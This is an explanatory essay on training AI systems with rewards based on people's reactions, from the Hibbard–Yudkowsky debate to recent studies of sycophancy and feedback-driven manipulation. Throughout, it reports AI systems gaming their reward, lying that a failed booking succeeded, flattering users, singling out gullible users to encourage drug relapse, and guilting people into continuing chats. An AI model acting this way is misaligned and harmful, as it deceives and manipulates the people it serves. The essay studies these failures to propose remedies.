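The argument over whether to reward machines for people's expressions predates these experiments. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed a way to keep people safe from machines much more intelligent than they are. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, which would use it to determine their reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. Hibbard called the result "unconditional love for all humans".

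Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2003 that such a machine could earn its reward by drugging people or by replacing them with vast numbers of tiny smiling mannequins. In a 2006 draft he asked whether the machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), a message to a mailing list, Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, enough food, freedom and friends, and unhappy when they are addicted to drugs. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

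He also expected recognition to improve. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he complained that Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that could control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley face from a human one. By then he had revised the proposal. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he pointed to his 2004 version, in which machines would keep relearning from people's agreement what counts as happiness. In a later message, he said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence based on the 2001 paper.

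Yudkowsky answered in the essay *Magical Categories* that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way someone wants. Any machine can detect that a photograph of a person differs from a drawing of a smiley face. Whether it counts both as smiles depends on the rule it has learned, and many rules fit the same training examples. He illustrates this with a story he says may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect clouds.

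Yudkowsky argued that even a machine that recognised exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles could fix people's faces in a permanent smile once it had the power. Until then it would seem to work well, because a weak machine can only get smiles by pleasing people. He thought the 2004 version had the same flaw, since a machine could manufacture things that met its definition of happiness.

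Hibbard was right that a capable machine could learn what makes people happy and could tell a face from a drawing, but this knowledge doesn't help if the reward comes from expressions. Hibbard cares about his wife, and he can hear how she is from her voice. A machine rewarded only for the sound might do just as well with the tape recording. Yudkowsky was right about this problem, although his examples require an enormously powerful machine. Hibbard later accepted much of the point, writing in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that his 2001 proposal might cause machines to alter people so that they express more happiness.

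Today's assistants can't directly control people's facial expressions, but they can reduce negative reactions through what they choose to say. They can change what people show, withhold what people don't want to hear, change the people themselves, or please the people whose reactions they detect best. Most of the evidence for these failures comes from systems that learn from typed replies and thumbs-up buttons, or whose makers profit when people keep chatting, so it applies to systems trained on faces only by analogy.

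### Changing the display

A system can get fewer frowns by making people less willing to show annoyance, without making them any less annoyed.

Suppose an airline's assistant tells 100 passengers that their flight is cancelled. Sixty are annoyed, and 30 of them frown. The assistant then tries adding, "I'm new here and I'm doing my best!" The same 60 are annoyed, but only 12 frown, because some don't want to be unkind. Training the assistant to avoid frowns would favour the plea, even though it doesn't help anyone get a flight. The assistant might also learn to announce cancellations while passengers are looking at something else, because it would then detect fewer frowns.

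People do spare a machine's feelings. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied chatbots that companies sell as friends or romantic partners. In one experiment, participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot wished some of them a peaceful day and tried to keep others from leaving, for example by pleading that it existed only for them or by pretending to grab their arm.

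The researchers read 250 conversations in which a participant had answered one of these manipulative messages. The participant repeated that they were leaving in 75% of them, but expressed discomfort or pushed back in only 15%. In 43% the participant was polite. One person whom the chatbot had "grabbed" offered to talk again after eight that evening. A system that treated the lack of an annoyed reply as success would have counted 85% of these conversations as successes, though most of the people in them were trying to leave.

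The replies were typed, so a camera might have caught some grimaces that the participants didn't put into words. But Hoque and colleagues found that people also smile when they are frustrated, so adding a camera could make the reward worse.

### Avoiding unwelcome truths

A listener reacts to bad news within seconds, but the benefit of hearing it may take weeks to appear. A reward based only on the reaction leaves out that benefit.

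Suppose 40% of people frown when a budget-checking assistant points out a mistake, and 5% frown when it calls the budget fine instead. If each frown earns a reward of −1, the average reward is −0.4 for pointing out the mistake and −0.05 for calling the budget fine. The assistant will learn to call the budget fine, even if everyone who frowned would have been grateful for the correction by the end of the week.

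Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this failure in simulation. They repeatedly retrained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on approval and disapproval from users played by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned it. After training, the model often told them the booking had succeeded.

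A milder version of this problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company didn't say how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

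OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, because users in a small trial appeared to like it and the release checks included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI had relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked. A company would make the same mistake if it trained an assistant to avoid frowns and then tested it by counting frowns.

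There is also experimental evidence that people approve of flattery that does them no good. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot they had set up either to endorse what the person had done or not to. Those who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality.

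The researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so some of these people may have been right, but that isn't why the chatbot endorsed them. In the *Science* version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in total, and find that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This doesn't prove that training on approval made those models flattering, but it does show that models produce flattery that such training could reward.

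### Changing the person

A system that talks to the same people for months can affect what they believe, want and expect, and so how they react later. A maths tutor might find that easy problems produce fewer frowns. After a term of easy problems, ordinary ones seem unfair to the student, so going back to them would produce more frowns than before.

The system can also reduce negative reactions by driving dissatisfied users away. If 30 of an assistant's 100 users dislike it and 20 of those 30 stop using it, the share of dissatisfied users falls from 30% to 12.5%, even though the assistant hasn't pleased anyone new. Hibbard described a more drastic version of this problem in 2001, when he warned that a machine rewarded for average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people.

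Williams and colleagues also tested whether a model would learn to influence users' decisions. Their simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and many more users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, since trying a first cigarette rarely leads people to give higher ratings.

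Their most worrying result came from simulated therapy conversations in which as few as 2% of users were gullible and would approve when the chatbot supported a harmful wish, such as a return to drugs. The rest disapproved of such support. The model learned to recognise the gullible users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

In the experiments, the reward alone produced manipulation without anyone designing it, even though the model had started with safety training. No real people took part, so the experiments can't show how often this happens in products.

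Some real companion apps try to influence users who are leaving, although it isn't clear why. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five apps, 37% of replies used tactics such as guilt or hinting at something the user would miss. The rates ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used these tactics.

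The tactics worked in the experiment with human participants. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after an ordinary goodbye, and 3.6 more when the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained why they stayed. The study doesn't show whether the apps learned these tactics from engagement data, followed instructions from their makers, or imitated clingy characters in fiction. But training a chatbot to prolong conversations would reward messages like these.

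*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI models to look for harmful influence in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. In about one in 1,300, the assistant's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Most often, the assistant agreed with what the user already believed, and the most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. Users typically asked for validation, got it, and built on it. They tended to rate conversations with this potential favourably, so a developer who trained on their ratings would risk producing more of them.

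### Serving the people who are easiest to read

Even if a system never manipulates anyone, its reward can favour the groups whose reactions the detector reads best.

Suppose an assistant can give customers a short explanation or a detailed one. Half the customers belong to group A, and the detector flags 80% of their negative reactions. The other half belong to group B, and the detector flags only 30% of theirs, perhaps because its training data included few people like them. The false-alarm rate is 10% for both groups. The flagged rates in the table follow from the formula in the previous section.

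| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation, real negative reactions | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Detailed explanation, real negative reactions | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Short explanation, flagged | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| Detailed explanation, flagged | 38% | 14% | 26% |

The detailed explanation is better for customers overall, but the system will learn to prefer the short one because it gets fewer flags.

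The reversal happens because the detector shrinks real differences more in group B than in group A. In the reward, the difference between the two explanations is multiplied by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0.7 for group A and 0.2 for group B. Each person in group A therefore counts 3.5 times as much as each person in group B. The system would choose the detailed explanation only if it helped group B more than 3.5 times as much as it hurt group A, but in the table it helps only twice as much.

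Unequal false-alarm rates can also reverse the ranking of two options if the system tends to use different options with different groups. Suppose everyone reacts badly to option X 30% of the time and to option Y 20% of the time, and the detector's hit rate is 60% for everyone. Its false-alarm rate is 10% for one group and 25% for another, as could happen with software that finds more anger in Black faces than in white ones. If 90% of the people who got X were in the first group and 90% of those who got Y were in the second, the detector flags X 26% of the time and Y 31%, so Y looks worse even though both groups react badly to it less often.

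A system that chose separately for each group would avoid the mistake in the table, even though it reads the two groups unequally. It would give group A the short explanation (24% flagged instead of 38%) and group B the detailed one (14% instead of 22%), which is what each group prefers. But personalisation can also let a system find the users who are easiest to exploit, as Williams and colleagues' model did when it singled out the gullible 2%.

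### The harm of ignoring distress

Supporters of learning from reactions can answer that a system that ignores them also does harm. It will keep explaining the holiday rota to someone close to tears, and it will learn only from people who complain, who may not be the ones it treats worst. When OpenAI explained what went wrong with its update, it still maintained that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

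Some of the people such a system ignored would be in serious trouble. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure, about 300,000 of them would contain such signs. Hibbard wanted machines to give unhappiness more weight than happiness so that they would concentrate on the people who most needed help.

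Dropping reactions doesn't remove the basic problem either, because the developer has to train on something else. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be open to manipulation too, though they think somewhat less so than users, because a model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate it and so can't tailor its manipulation to them.

These are good reasons for a system to notice distress and respond to it, but much weaker reasons to reward the system whenever no distress appears. A hospital wants nurses who notice pain, but it would be unwise to base their pay on how few patients express it. A system does need some reward to learn which responses help, and most of the proposed remedies are attempts to find a better one.

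### Asking instead of rewarding

The most cautious remedy is to leave suspected reactions out of the reward and use them only as a reason to check in with the person. The system is then not rewarded for suppressing frowns. A false alarm leads to one needless question, whereas in training it would affect replies to everyone.

This fails if the developer rewards favourable answers to the question. The system could then learn to ask "All good?" in a cheerful voice, and people would politely agree. Asking also does little for people whose reactions the detector misses. In the example of the two explanations, 80% of the annoyed customers in group A would be asked, compared with 30% of those in group B.

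A developer can reduce the second problem by also asking a few people at random, whatever their faces show, because some of them will be people the detector missed. If they answer honestly, the developer can also use their answers to estimate the hit and false-alarm rates for each group, which can't be estimated from the flags alone.

### Waiting for a considered judgement

Another remedy is to pair the immediate reaction with what the person thinks later. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Lee and colleagues' experiment with faces and final ratings gives some support for combining immediate and later reactions. Companion apps provide another reason to do so, since in De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment the tactics that kept people talking also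 made them more inclined to stop using the app.

The budget example shows when waiting helps. A month later, each person reports being glad of the assistant's advice (+1) or sorry (−1). Of those who heard about their mistake, 90% are glad, for an average of 0.8. Of those whom the assistant reassured, 80% have since discovered the mistake and are sorry, and the rest are glad, for an average of −0.6. If w is the weight on the later judgement, the rewards are:

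**pointing out the mistake: −0.4(1 − w) + 0.8w**

**calling the budget fine: −0.05(1 − w) − 0.6w**

Pointing out the mistake earns more once w exceeds 0.2, so even a modest weight on the later judgement makes honesty pay.

But suppose that only 10% of the reassured people ever discover the mistake. The other 90% are still glad, so the average later judgement across all the reassured people is also 0.8. Giving more weight to later judgements then can't make the reward for honesty higher than the reward for reassurance. Waiting corrects the reward only if enough people discover the mistake.

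*Who's in Charge?* describes about 50 cases in which users sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, typically to a partner or relative, and frequently regretted it at once. A later rating from these users could show that regret. The paper also describes about 50 cases in which users adopted false beliefs, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, and acted on them. Most of these users still held those beliefs, so they might well have given a favourable rating even later.

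Hibbard's 2014 remedy avoids this by using the judgement of people as they are now. His machine would build a detailed model of each person and use it to predict how that person would rate a possible future. Giving people a permanent smile, or otherwise changing them so that they approve of the future, would not raise the ratings, because they come from models made before the change. But the remedy requires an extremely accurate model of everyone, and it may undervalue changes of mind that people have good reason to make, as when a student comes to love a subject they had dreaded.

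A cruder version is possible today. Before the assistant looks at anything, it can ask whether the person wants to hear about mistakes even when hearing about them is annoying. The developer can then score the assistant on whether it followed the person's answer, rather than on the person's facial expression in response.

### Limiting optimisation

The harder a system searches for replies that avoid frowns, the more likely it is to find a trick. Suppose that 1 in 100 of an assistant's possible replies suppresses frowns by a trick, such as pleading, and that these replies always score best. If the assistant generates four replies and uses the highest-scoring one, it will use a trick about 4% of the time. If it generates 100, it will use a trick 63% of the time, and with 500, 99% of the time.

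Developers can stop training early, or penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as Lee and colleagues did. They can also cap the reward, so that the system earns no more for a listener who looks delighted than for one who looks calm. All three methods give up some of the improvement that training was supposed to bring.

Safeguards may not be enough when a model can easily find tricks that earn reward. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce it, even when that data made up three quarters of the total. The added data improved the model's scores on safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

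They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the trained model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A filter can remove only the harm it detects, and a remark about the weather looks like ordinary conversation.

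### Auditing by group

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a model gives harmful advice in half of its conversations with a vulnerable 2% of users and in none of its others, the overall rate is 1%. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 with vulnerable users. When Williams and colleagues trained a model with users of whom 2% were gullible, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

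Auditors therefore have to check each group separately and review more conversations from small groups than a random sample would contain. Choosing the groups is difficult because a company may know its users' ages and languages but probably has no record of who is lonely, gullible or hard to read.

The audit also needs better evidence than the detector's own flags. The short explanation annoys group B three times as often as group A, but according to the flags in the earlier table, group A reacts worse to both explanations. An auditor who relied on the flags would conclude that group A needed more help.

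The same is true of attempts to build fairness into the reward. Hibbard considers a rule based on the ideas of the philosopher John Rawls, which replaces the average score with the score of the worst-off person. He doubts that it is practical, because the machine would help only the least contented, and some people are inconsolable. In the example, the rule works if the developer knows the real rates. The worst-off group reacts badly to the short explanation 60% of the time and to the detailed one 40%, so the system chooses the detailed one. But somebody has to ask group B to find out that they are annoyed. If the developer applies the rule to the flags instead, the worst rates are 24% for the short explanation and 38% for the detailed one, so the system chooses the short one again.
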